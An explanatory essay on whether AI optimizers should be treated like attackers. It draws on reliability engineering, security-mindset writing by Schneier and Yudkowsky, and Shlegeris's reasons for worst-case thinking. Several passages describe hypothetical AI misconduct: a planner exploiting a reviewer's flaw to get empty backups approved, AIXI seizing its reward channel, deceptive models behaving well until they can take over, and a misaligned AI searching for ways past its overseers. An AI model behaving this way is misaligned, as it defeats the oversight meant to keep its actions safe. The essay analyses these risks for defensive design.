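# Should engineers treat powerful AI optimizers as attackers?

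## Accidents, attackers and optimizers

Some writers on AI safety argue that engineers should treat a powerful AI system roughly as a bank treats a thief, by assuming it will find any weakness left open, even one that an honest customer would be unlikely to stumble on. Others think the comparison is misleading because a thief comes from outside with his own aims, while developers train an AI system and can change it.

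The argument borrows from two older engineering practices. Reliability engineering estimates and lowers failure rates under expected conditions of use. Security engineering, as the computer scientist Ross Anderson described it in his *Curriculum Vitae*, is building systems that stay dependable in the face of "malice, error or mischance". Reliability engineers also deal with error and mischance, but malice changes how engineers calculate the risk of failure, which is easiest to see with spare parts.

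### Failure rates and spare parts

The basic measure in reliability engineering is the failure rate, which is the share of uses in which a part fails or the number of failures per thousand hours. Engineers can't determine this rate from a blueprint, so they estimate it by running the part under conditions that resemble its expected use and counting the failures. The estimate holds only for those conditions. A pump that fails once in a thousand starts on clean water may fail far more often on muddy water.

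When one part is not good enough, engineers usually add redundancy, a second part that can do the same job. Suppose that each part fails 1% of the time and that the system fails only when both fail at once. If the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, the system fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 uses. That is a hundredfold improvement over a single part. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) do the same calculation for software. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. They add that claims of independence are hard to justify and rarely correct.

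Software fails because of its author's mistakes rather than wear, and a program given the same input in the same state will fail again every time. Engineers hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes, so that if several versions of a program voted, the correct ones would outvote the faulty one. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to qualify for the experiment. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of operation.

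Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, gives about 127 as the expected number if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the work, and they suspected that some parts of the problem were simply harder than others and led people to make similar mistakes. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

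The experiment also shows that a short test can easily miss rare faults. One mistake made its program fail in 607 of the million runs. A fault that rare has roughly an 89% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

AI systems that write code show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to a range of coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed a 200-case screen. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures clustered around one geometric mistake, which agents from different vendors made in three programming languages. Even so, three programs deciding by majority vote failed on 131 inputs, while a single program failed on 387 on average. As long as inputs arrive at random, shared mistakes reduce the benefit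 of redundancy but don't eliminate it.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

The multiplication also assumes that inputs keep arriving in the same proportions as during testing. This assumption is easy to miss because it is nearly always true of pumps. For two programs, the 0.01% is the share of ordinary traffic on which both fail. An attacker who knows one input that makes both programs fail can send it every time, so the pair will fail every time he uses it, despite its measured failure rate of 0.01%.

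Independent failures would not be enough to protect the defender. If two programs each fail independently on 1% of inputs, both fail on one input in 10,000, which gives the attacker about a hundred in every million to choose from. The defender needs there to be no such inputs, or none that anyone can find. The worst of the trios that Ron and colleagues tested failed on 419 inputs in a million. A user with random inputs would hit one of these about once in 2,400 runs, but someone who understood the geometric mistake could construct one at will.

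Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) reports the security researcher Crispin Cowan's general conclusion that redundancy deals with random faults, and that flaws triggered by attackers need different protections. Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious. They report that the main objection to redundancy in security is that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defence can easily defeat a second. They answer that the value of redundancy depends on the system and the threats it faces, and that spare servers, communication lines and copies of data help keep a service running after an attacker has done some damage. They also argue that probability has a place in security. System owners do not know who will attack or when, so they can still reason about, say, the expected time to the first successful intrusion. But they cannot assume that the rate of intrusions stays constant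 afterwards, because intruders who have found a hole may use it intensively until someone closes it. Littlewood and Strigini also describe a kind of redundancy that works better against an enemy than copying does, in which each layer of defence is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the other layers.

To build such layers a designer has to imagine the attack first, and security specialists regard this as a habit of mind that most engineers lack. The best-known account of it is by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, an essay he also published as *The Security Mindset*, holds that engineers think about how to make things work and security people about how to make them fail. His example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that links it to one owner. The intended use is to paint it on one's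 own valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police. Nothing in the product has to malfunction for this to work. No count of failures under normal use would have turned it up either, since normal users do not frame their neighbours. (The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later took over the phrase "security mindset" and made it stricter.)

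*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, argues that a clever adversary can often combine several harmless oddities into a dangerous one, so it is safer to remove an oddity than to trust one's own judgement that nothing can come of it. One reader disagreed in the comments, writing that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human adversary, and that he models failures as deliberate attacks even when no intelligent agent is involved. If he is right, the two practices differ less than Schneier suggests, and whether a system has an enemy matters less than how many chances it has to go wrong.

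Cryptography offers the clearest record of how an enemy makes engineering harder. In 1995 Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* examined cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are to one another. Designers often got these protocols wrong, even though a protocol may have only two to five messages. One published protocol stood for twelve years before anyone noticed a disastrous flaw, and another, which Needham had helped design, stood for seventeen. Both flaws are harmless unless someone on the network deliberately relays or alters messages. Anderson and Needham attributed the difficulty to a hostile opponent, who makes the network behave like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They called this programming Satan's computer, and contrasted it with the everyday job of programming Murphy's,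 named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) explains that programmers face random errors and mistakes on Murphy's computer, and an intelligent and malicious adversary on Satan's.

According to the 1995 paper, however, surveys of banking systems and utility meters found that most real security failures came from people exploiting simple mistakes in design and management, while brilliant attacks on the mathematics were rare. A designer who prepares only for the most capable attacker may overlook these mistakes.

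This history led to two ways of designing. A designer who makes the average-case assumption prepares for failures at the rate they occur in typical use. A designer who makes the worst-case assumption works as if somebody or something will find and use any flaw, however rarely it shows up in typical use.

### A planner and its reviewer

Suppose a company uses an AI system, the planner, to propose plans for its computer network, such as how to move a customer database to new machines or which old accounts to close. A reviewer checks each plan, and the company carries out only the plans the reviewer approves. The reviewer might be a person, a second AI system or an automatic test.

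The reviewer is an evaluator, meaning anything that scores or approves an AI's output. The overseer is the whole system that supervises the planner, including the reviewer and the staff who write the reviewer's instructions, read the logs and can switch the planner off. An optimizer is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score well by some measure. Here the options are plans and the measure is the reviewer's verdict.

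Suppose the reviewer has a flaw that makes it approve any plan containing a step called "back up the data", even if the backup copies an empty folder. Such a plan is an edge case, a rare input on which an evaluator behaves in a way its designers did not intend. If one plan in 10,000 is like this, and the planner writes its plans without regard to the reviewer, the company can estimate the damage as it would for a pump. It would expect one bad approval in 10,000 plans and could decide whether that is tolerable.

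The estimate stops being safe once an optimizer searches for plans that will be approved. The search keeps plans that score well, and a plan with an empty backup scores as well as one with a real backup and may be quicker to write. Whether the search settles on such plans depends on whether it finds them and whether they score higher than the honest ones, not on whether anyone wishes the company harm.

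A cautious company might add a second reviewer and multiply the two failure rates. The obvious way to get a second reviewer cheaply is to run another copy of the same AI model, but evidence from programming suggests that a second copy is worth much less than multiplying the rates implies. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs by twelve models for 224 problems and had the programs vote in groups of three or five. The groups achieved 0.43 and 0.44 of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and less than 0.3 when all the programs came from one model. The figures do not carry over to reviewing plans, which is a different job from writing code, and nobody in the study was searching for shared mistakes.

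### Where the search comes from

Four things could be doing the searching in the planner's case, and people who disagree about the security comparison often have different ones in mind.

The optimizer can be the training process. Developers may train the planner by having it write many plans and adjusting it to make the kinds the reviewer approved more likely. This procedure is mathematical and has no model of the company. If the reviewer happens to approve plans that produce empty backups, training can make the planner favor such plans. The planner will then do so in every later job, without any representation of the reviewer or its flaw.

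A selection procedure can search even if nobody trains the planner any further. Suppose the company asks for a hundred plans for the same job, has the reviewer score them all, and carries out the one with the highest score. The search happens in the comparison, and the company can strengthen or weaken it by changing the number of plans. Search pressure is the general term for how strongly a process favours high-scoring options over typical ones.

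A capable deployed planner may draft several plans before it submits one, predict how the reviewer will respond, and revise after a rejection. This case most resembles an attack, because the same system looks for a weakness in the review and exploits it. Its motive can still vary. It may only be trying to get a plan approved, or it may need the approval to pursue an aim that its overseers do not share.

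The last case is the outside attacker, the usual subject of computer security. A criminal might plant text in a document that the planner reads, hoping that the planner will produce a harmful plan and the reviewer will approve it. The criminal is malicious in the full sense, and no one at the company can retrain him or control how many attempts he makes.

These can also combine, as when an attacker uses his own selection procedure to find the text that works best. But they differ in the information they have about the reviewer, how many tries they get and how much control the overseer has over them, so a defence that works against one may be useless against another. For example, capping the number of plans that compete for approval weakens a selection procedure but doesn't affect a habit the model has already learned in training.

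Advocates of copying security practice argue that a strong enough optimizer will find the edge cases a reviewer misjudges, however rare they are among ordinary plans. They conclude that overseers should assume the worst case even when nobody intends harm. Critics reply that a training process is not an enemy, and that work on remote flaws takes effort away from more likely failures.

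## The argument for treating a strong optimizer like an attacker

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. In 2017 he published two fictional dialogues about computer security, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page in an online encyclopedia that carried much of his writing on AI, applies the same ideas to AI directly. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

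1. Evaluators have flaws. They approve some outputs that their designers would reject if they understood them.
2. These outputs are rare among typical ones, so ordinary testing seldom turns one up.
3. An optimizer keeps outputs because they score well, and an output that exploits a flaw can score as well as an honest one, or better. The stronger the search, the likelier it is to settle on such an output.
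4. A failure rate measured on typical outputs therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate under search.
5. Some failures can't be undone, so the overseer may not get the chance to find the flaw, fix it and try again.

Anyone who accepts all five claims has a reason to assume the worst case, at least where a mistake would be irreversible. Few engineers would dispute that evaluators have rare flaws. Most of the disagreement is about whether real optimizers search hard enough to find those flaws, and whether the resulting failures would be irreversible.

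### One kilobyte of input

The dialogues are between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional who argues Yudkowsky's side. Amber wonders why security needs to be a separate subject when every programmer is already trying to make computers do what people want. Coral asks her to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Coral supposes that 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer did not intend.

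That is far more bad inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it is only 10^100 out of 10^2,400 inputs, or one in 10^2,300. A computer given a billion random inputs a second would need about 10^2,291 seconds, on average, to receive a bad one, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A reliability engineer would call the program perfect, but Coral argues that somebody who understands it may still find a bad input, because he does not choose inputs at random.

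The example shows that random testing can't rule out bad inputs, but it doesn't show that a search will find one. To do better than chance, a search needs some information about where the flaws lie, which it might get from its failed attempts or sometimes from the program's own code. For example, if the programmer forgot to check the length of an input, anyone who reads the code can see that an overlong one will overwrite other parts of the computer's memory.

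A program's response time can also reveal information. In an example from Arbital, a program guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. Its builder has a sound mathematical proof that it only ever replies yes or no, but the proof doesn't cover how long each reply takes. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. If the password consists of lower-case letters, there are 26^20 possibilities, or about 2 × 10^28. Someone who can measure the delay can work out each letter separately, which takes at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out the noise.

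An optimizer gets this kind of information whenever an evaluator returns a score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes when a main AI system is likely to exploit a "helper" system that assists in making it safe. Exploitation is more likely if developers train the main system on the helper's signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely if the training goal is largely independent of the helper's reports. The main system's ability also matters, including how much computing power it has for developing an exploit. So a reviewer whose scores feed back into the planner's training is more exposed than an auditor whose findings never reach the training process, even if both have the same flaws.

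### Selection more than hostility

Amber takes Coral's point to be that security is harder because the programmer faces an adversary who may be more intelligent. Coral replies that this is almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." An attacker's intelligence makes no difference if a program has no bad inputs. When there are some, the trouble comes from anything that systematically selects for them, because the selection can reach program behaviour the designer never imagined.

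Yudkowsky thinks the selecting can be done by something other than a hostile human. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI picks whatever actions it predicts will maximize a numerical reward. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the reward and use it to train AIXI to behave as they wished. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward channel from its creators. AIXI would still be working correctly if it did this, because it is defined only to maximize the reward.

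In another of Arbital's examples, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested at a conference that an AI motivated to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Science does help with compression, because someone who knows the law behind a set of observations can describe them more briefly. But the AI could do much better by arranging for a device to encrypt a long string of zeros and later reveal the key. The data would look random and impossible to compress until the key was revealed, when they would shrink to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had compared science only with doing nothing, not with all the other ways of scoring well that an optimizer would consider.

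Both cases are thought experiments, and AIXI can't run on any real computer because it would need unlimited computation. We can't use them to estimate how often trained systems behave this way. But they show that the action that scores best on a measure can be one the measure's author would hate, even if the optimizer has no flaws or ill will.

The second dialogue turns this into a general claim. Amber has invested in a company that makes drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets, and its founder expects ordinary testing to show whether the drones crash or give away too much money. Coral answers that methods good enough to fix the bugs that many users run into can still leave holes that appear only under "adverse optimization pressure". She suggests that the same may hold for any complex system under strong optimization, whether the pressure is external or internal. Including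 internal pressure extends the argument from computer security to AI, because the system that the engineers are building can itself search for weak points.

### Hiding a password and removing the need to hide it

If hostility isn't the essential thing, imagining enemies isn't enough of a defence. Yudkowsky therefore divides Schneier's security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining an attack and blocking it. The harder one is finding the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system so that it no longer needs them.

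His example is a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid, worried that an attacker will read the file, puts it in a protected part of the disk. Amber proposes encrypting it as well. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may find the key too. She could encrypt that key, hide a second key elsewhere, and repeat the process until there were seven keys.

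Coral objects that the seven keys, like redundant programs, do not fail independently. An attacker who has read both the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which will also get him the other six keys. Each extra hiding place also needs extra code, which may contain a bug that lets him in. Arbital gives a historical example from 1926, when the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a wheel that sent each letter back through the mechanism a second time. The wheel made the cipher more complicated, but it also prevented the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

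The better solution is to store a one-way hash, a scrambled version of the password that is easy to compute but practically impossible to unscramble. When a user types a password, the computer scrambles it in the same way and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file still doesn't have a password he can type in, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

Hashing still requires the designer to assume that nobody can reverse the hash and that users won't choose easily guessed passwords. Yudkowsky accepts this and keeps the other protections as fallbacks. Coral would still stop outsiders from reading the file, in case the hash is broken, and would mix random characters into each password before hashing it, in case somebody chose a weak one. But she wants one main defence that should work on its own, instead of relying on several weaker ones.

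Near the end of the first dialogue, Coral suggests an exercise for learning the harder skill. The designer writes down why the system is safe, using only neutral statements of fact. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it is only a claim that the attacker fails. Coral replaces it with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If there are 2^50 equally likely passwords (about 1.1 × 10^15), a trillion guesses would find a given one less than 0.1% of the time.

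She then asks why anyone should believe the limit of a trillion. She answers that the system refuses guesses less than a second apart, and that the attacker keeps going for less than a month on fewer than 300,000 connections. That allows at most about 780 billion guesses, which is under the limit. So even a designer with the full security mindset assumes that the attacker can make only a stated number of guesses, and checks whether she believes that number. Similarly, someone relying on the planner's reviewer would have to say how many plans the planner could try and what it would learn from each rejection.

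The planner also shows the difference between the two skills. A company that had heard about empty backups could tell the reviewer to reject them, which would stop that trick but leave the reviewer's other flaws. Or it could keep the old database until staff had successfully restored the backup on a separate machine. Then, even if the reviewer approved a worthless backup, the company would lose some time but no data.

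### Bridges, ciphers and harmless oddities

Arbital compares two engineering problems to explain why designers should expect their own ideas to fail. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, while a cryptographer has to find a cipher that withstands every attack opponents can think of. In logical terms, the first problem has the form "there exists a design that works", and the second has the form "there exists a design such that, for all attacks, the attack fails". A solution to the second is harder to find and harder to verify, because the failure of a hundred attacks is evidence, but not proof, that the next one will fail.

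Arbital offers the contrast between bridges and ciphers as a metaphor, and it is a loose one, because a bridge also has to stand under every load it is rated for. But a new cipher will probably fail because attackers search for its flaws, while gusts of wind aren't aimed at a bridge's weakest joint, so a competent bridge design will probably work. Arbital gives three reasons to expect AI safety proposals to resemble ciphers: the AI will apply powerful optimization to whatever criterion its designers give it, most earlier proposals have turned out to be incomplete, and nobody has built a smarter-than-human AI before, whereas people have built many bridges.

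A designer who expects failure also reacts differently to small anomalies. In the CITP post on "harmless failures", the computer scientist Ed Felten describes companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails, so they gave a made-up return address on a domain they did not own. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including returned copies of misaddressed messages that contained bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Avoiding a domain they didn't control would have protected the companies, even if they had foreseen none of this.

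Yudkowsky draws a stronger lesson from the same story. An ordinary paranoid asks how likely an attacker is to register the domain, and probably decides that he has more urgent problems. A person with the harder skill notices that he was wrong to believe the replies went nowhere. For the same reason, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every bug that could crash the system as a serious security hole. They didn't expect the crash, so they don't understand the code as well as they thought and can't say what else it might do.

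NASA holds its software to a similar standard even though it has no enemy. In Arbital's example, engineers discover that a space probe's operating system would crash if seven planets lined up perfectly. They would fix the bug even though the planets won't line up during the mission, because the system isn't supposed to crash at all and there's no reason to keep code that can. Arbital recommends that AI designers treat strange failures the same way, but its reason differs from the one in security, where a small flaw is worrying because an attacker may combine it with others. If an AI algorithm recommends something terrible in a bizarre case, that suggests it is the wrong algorithm, and heavy optimization may expose the same error in a place where nobody thought to look.

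Working like this takes a lot of time and effort, and both texts acknowledge that it is often not worth it. Arbital says the makers of a word processor can wait until a customer complains. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that fixing bugs as they show up is probably the best use of resources for software that handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone. For a new kind of system that does have to be robust, she expects security to add at least 50% to the development time, or two years if that is less, and she calls this very optimistic. She also says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the operating system Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't check that much code. These are a fictional character's estimates and nobody has measured them, but they show that Yudkowsky is recommending a precaution that takes a lot of work.

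Coral also insists that engineers can't add robustness to a finished product. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a professional who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, makes the same point about AI. Its author used to teach software developers that "security doesn't happen by accident", and expects the same to be true of making AI systems do what people intend.

### Not having to outwit the AI

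Yudkowsky and Arbital advise against relying on containment to hold a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Arbital adapts a saying of Schneier's about two kinds of cryptography, one that keeps out your kid sister and one that keeps out major governments. Security that could stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants would be a third kind, which Arbital describes as unobtainable. Even if engineers achieved it, it would be very hard for them to know that they had. One difficulty is that any useful AI has to tell people things, and nothing guarantees that human brains are secure against what it tells them.

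Security professionals have no choice about facing attackers. AI developers do, at least in principle, because they decide what to build. Arbital's first line of defence is therefore an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone or disable other safety measures. Walls and alarms can be sensible additions in case that fails, but the plan should not depend on winning a contest of wits. So the advice to treat an optimizer like an attacker applies mainly to the design stage. Designers should examine a proposal as suspiciously as if an attacker were going to use it, so that they don't end up building one. (A commenter under the page found it reasonable to assume that maximizers will maximize very well, but considerably more speculative that training might produce a malicious superintelligence.)

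The page proposes checking a design with the Omni Test: would this AI hurt us, or want to defeat our other safety measures, if it were omniscient and omnipotent? If so, the designers have built the wrong AI, even if it is much too weak to do any damage. Their design relies on the assumption that the AI is weak, just as a computer system might rely on the assumption that nobody can read the password file, and a better design would not need that assumption.

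Yudkowsky argues that an AI that would do harm if it could is already spending computing power looking for ways to do it, and only its failure to find one keeps people safe. He says that engineers should never run a search that will hurt them "if the search comes up non-empty", instead of relying on the ordinary paranoia of blocking possible results one at a time.

The planner's selection procedure fails this test. The company asked for the plan with the highest score from the reviewer, and with unlimited options that plan might be one that exploits the reviewer's worst mistake. Capping the number of plans makes a bad result less likely, but the planner still selects for the highest score. The company would have to select for something closer to a plan's actual quality, which is difficult because the reviewer's score is its only measure of quality.

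That difficulty applies to the whole approach. Nobody can make an AI omnipotent to see what it does, so developers can only predict what it would do by knowing what it is trying to achieve. If they trained it, they selected for behaviour that their evaluators approved, and those evaluators have flaws. An AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone wouldn't need perfect containment, but developers would still need a way to build such an AI and to tell that they had succeeded.

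Yudkowsky's more practical suggestions reduce the number of things a developer has to guess correctly. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly overnight, while its operators were asleep, he replied that the developer shouldn't have to guess. The system could measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a programmer had checked the results. It could also wait for an operator to approve each new capability before using it, so that nobody had to notice a problem and press a button in time. Safety would then no longer depend on the operator's speed, but it would still depend on the operator, who is also an evaluator, being able to tell which capabilities are safe.

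### Failures that leave no second try

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review by Kraus (2025) in Lawfare, summarises the relevant chapter, "A Cursed Problem", which compares making a superintelligence safe with three kinds of engineering. Defects in space probes often show up only after launch, when the probe is out of reach. Nuclear reactions can escalate faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be small. Computer defences have to hold against every edge case that an intelligent adversary might exploit, and with AI the adversary could be the system they are meant to contain.

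The space probe supports the claim that some failures can't be undone. In the book's online supplement, quoted at length in the LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. Making a colleague the mock dictator of a town would show little about how he would behave as the real dictator of a country, because the townspeople could still stop him. For the same reason, a safety method can have an excellent record on weak systems and still fail the first time an AI has a realistic chance of taking over.

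One participant answered that there will be many Bobs, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last. If they tended to pursue hidden goals, he or she argued, this would probably appear in a series of growing failures long before any of them could take over the world. Others replied that a system clever enough to succeed later might also be clever enough to behave well until then, and that a real opportunity to seize power is hard to fake in a test. The kilobyte example can't settle this disagreement, because it is about finding flaws, and the two sides disagree about how much developers would learn from the flaws that came to light first.

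Kraus finds the chapter's case for extreme difficulty weaker than it looks. He writes that historical analogies are informative but "risk mistaken parallels", especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, since weapons don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus calls this another analogy and offers one that suggests the opposite. Nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence, as of late 2025, were mostly comparatively harmless chat assistants.

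This reply is a stronger objection to the book's confidence than to the reasoning about search. Whether an optimizer will find a reviewer's flaw depends on the flaw, the score and the strength of the search, not on how closely AI resembles a space probe or a bank. But Kraus also doubts that a clean break will separate systems weak enough to study safely from the first system too powerful to correct, and that doubt bears directly on the last step of the argument. If early failures are survivable and informative, developers can fix many of them as they appear, as Coral would fix bugs in harmless software.

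## Different reasons for assuming the worst

Even Yudkowsky's fictional security expert would leave most software to ordinary bug-fixing, so engineers need to decide when assuming the worst is worthwhile. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it could, and thinks that people often confuse them. The confusion matters when somebody objects that a feared scenario is far-fetched, because the right reply for some of the reasons is that the scenario is likely, and for others that it is unlikely but still worth working on.

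Shlegeris credits his colleague Mary Phuong with a simpler division into two questions: when should we believe that things will go badly, because they in fact will, and when should we focus our efforts on worlds where they go badly? Answering the first requires a forecast, while answering the second requires a decision about where to focus effort. People can make that decision without being pessimistic, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes a similar ambiguity in the word "conservative". Predicting that a new technology will have modest effects may sound conservative, but a conservative decision means "not gambling the future on your technology being low-impact".

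### When the bad outcome is likely

The reason closest to computer security is that something is optimizing against you. Shlegeris imagines a team of ten smart people checking the proposed actions of a misaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what its developers want, for hidden tricks. He expects the AI to propose something harmful that the team misses. In this situation, he thinks Yudkowsky is basically right and designers should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

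If someone calls a particular trick far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that it is weird compared with most actions, but say that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The sceptic then has to argue that no such selection is happening, that there are no bad actions to find, or that they are too hard for the AI to find. Shlegeris is sometimes sceptical himself. He gives less weight than Yudkowsky to the possibility that an AI becomes so capable during training that it escapes from an isolated computer by exploiting unknown physics. He thinks a misaligned AI would probably wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they would want to do early so they could make money from it.

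Another reason for pessimism is that most of the available options are bad, even though nothing is selecting for bad ones. Shlegeris takes his example from Hubinger and colleagues. Their *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training can arrive at a deceptive model in more ways than at a reliably aligned one. A deceptive model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Someone who accepts this argument need not concede that the danger is far-fetched. They can reply that the situation really is about that bad, and that the two sides should argue about what share of the options are bad.

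Shlegeris thinks that alignment researchers often mix up these two reasons, and he had caught himself doing it days before he wrote the post. The mistake is easy to make because both reasons can apply to the same AI system at different times. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score. Gradient descent has no intent to cause harm, so if rare misaligned models could pass through training, the risk depends on how common they are, because a model that training never produces can't do any harm. But once training has produced a misaligned model, that model may look for a way past its overseers, and the risk then depends on whether one exists.

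If chance determines which model training produces, a partial fix can remove most of the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training is equally likely to produce any of a million models, and that 100 of them are misaligned in a way the evaluators would miss. Each training run then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one of those 100. If the developers find a way to rule out 90 of them, the risk falls by about nine-tenths, to about 1 in 100,000.

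Suppose the planner from the earlier example is misaligned and its reviewer has 100 flaws, each of which the planner has an independent 50% chance of finding. If the company fixes 90 of them, the planner still has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If the company fixes 99, the chance is still 50%. This is why Shlegeris says that removing some but not all of a misaligned AI's strategies hasn't achieved much.

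His rule depends on the AI being good at searching, however. If the planner had only a 1% chance of finding each flaw, fixing 90 of the 100 would reduce its chance of finding any from 63% to about 10%, which is well worth doing. The training example has a weak point too, because it assumes that all the models are equally likely. Training favours whatever the reviewer rewards, empty backups included, so some bad models will turn up more often than their share of the million would suggest. (Whether this makes training adversarial is a separate dispute.)

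Shlegeris also passes on a reason from Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that people tend to be too optimistic, as when they underestimate how long a project will take. Shlegeris doesn't say in the post how someone who assumes the worst for this reason should answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Presumably they would point out that people who dismiss possible failures have a poor record. That would be a reason to expect more trouble overall, but it wouldn't make any particular scenario more believable.

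### Working on problems that probably won't happen

Two more of Shlegeris's reasons apply even if the sceptic is right that a scenario is improbable. One is that effort may do the most good in worlds that are worse than expected. To explain why, he supposes that humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends on the gap between how much progress researchers make and how hard the problem turns out to be, and that it follows a logistic curve:

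P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of success. The slope is 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.0099 when P is 1% or 99%. A small amount of extra progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the middle as at either of those extremes, where the outcome is nearly settled.

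An optimist might think there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk. She would then put the overall risk of catastrophe at only about 6%. A project that helps only if the problem is hard is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 on this scale, while one that helps only if it is easy is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. So she should choose the project for the hard world, even though she thinks that world is unlikely. She can agree with the sceptic that the hard world would be surprisingly bad, and explain that she is working on it because she can make the biggest difference there. The answer could change if many other people were already working on the hard world, or if progress there were much slower.

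By the same calculation, a pessimist who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely should do the opposite and concentrate on worlds that are better than she expects, because her work will hardly matter in the others. Shlegeris reads *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* this way. Coral thinks a careless project is so unlikely to produce a secure system that helping it make small improvements isn't worth her time. The calculation therefore supports studying surprisingly bad scenarios only for people who put the risk of catastrophe below 50%, though Shlegeris says many prominent alignment researchers put it substantially lower.

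The other reason is that many unlikely failures can add up. Shlegeris calls the practice of eliminating them "Murphyjitsu". His example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. He doesn't think this is a very likely way for the world to end, but he guesses that there are a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.1% chance of happening, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be 9.5%. Eliminating half of them would reduce it to 4.9%, and this partial progress helps because nobody is searching through the scenarios that remain. On this argument, some people should spend time on such scenarios even though each is probably far-fetched.

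The severity of a possible harm often decides where people take precautions, but severity alone is not one of the six reasons for assuming the worst. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers only severe risks, because developers can't wait to see such harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. The paper treats most other risks as ones where developers can wait.

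### Pessimism as a research method

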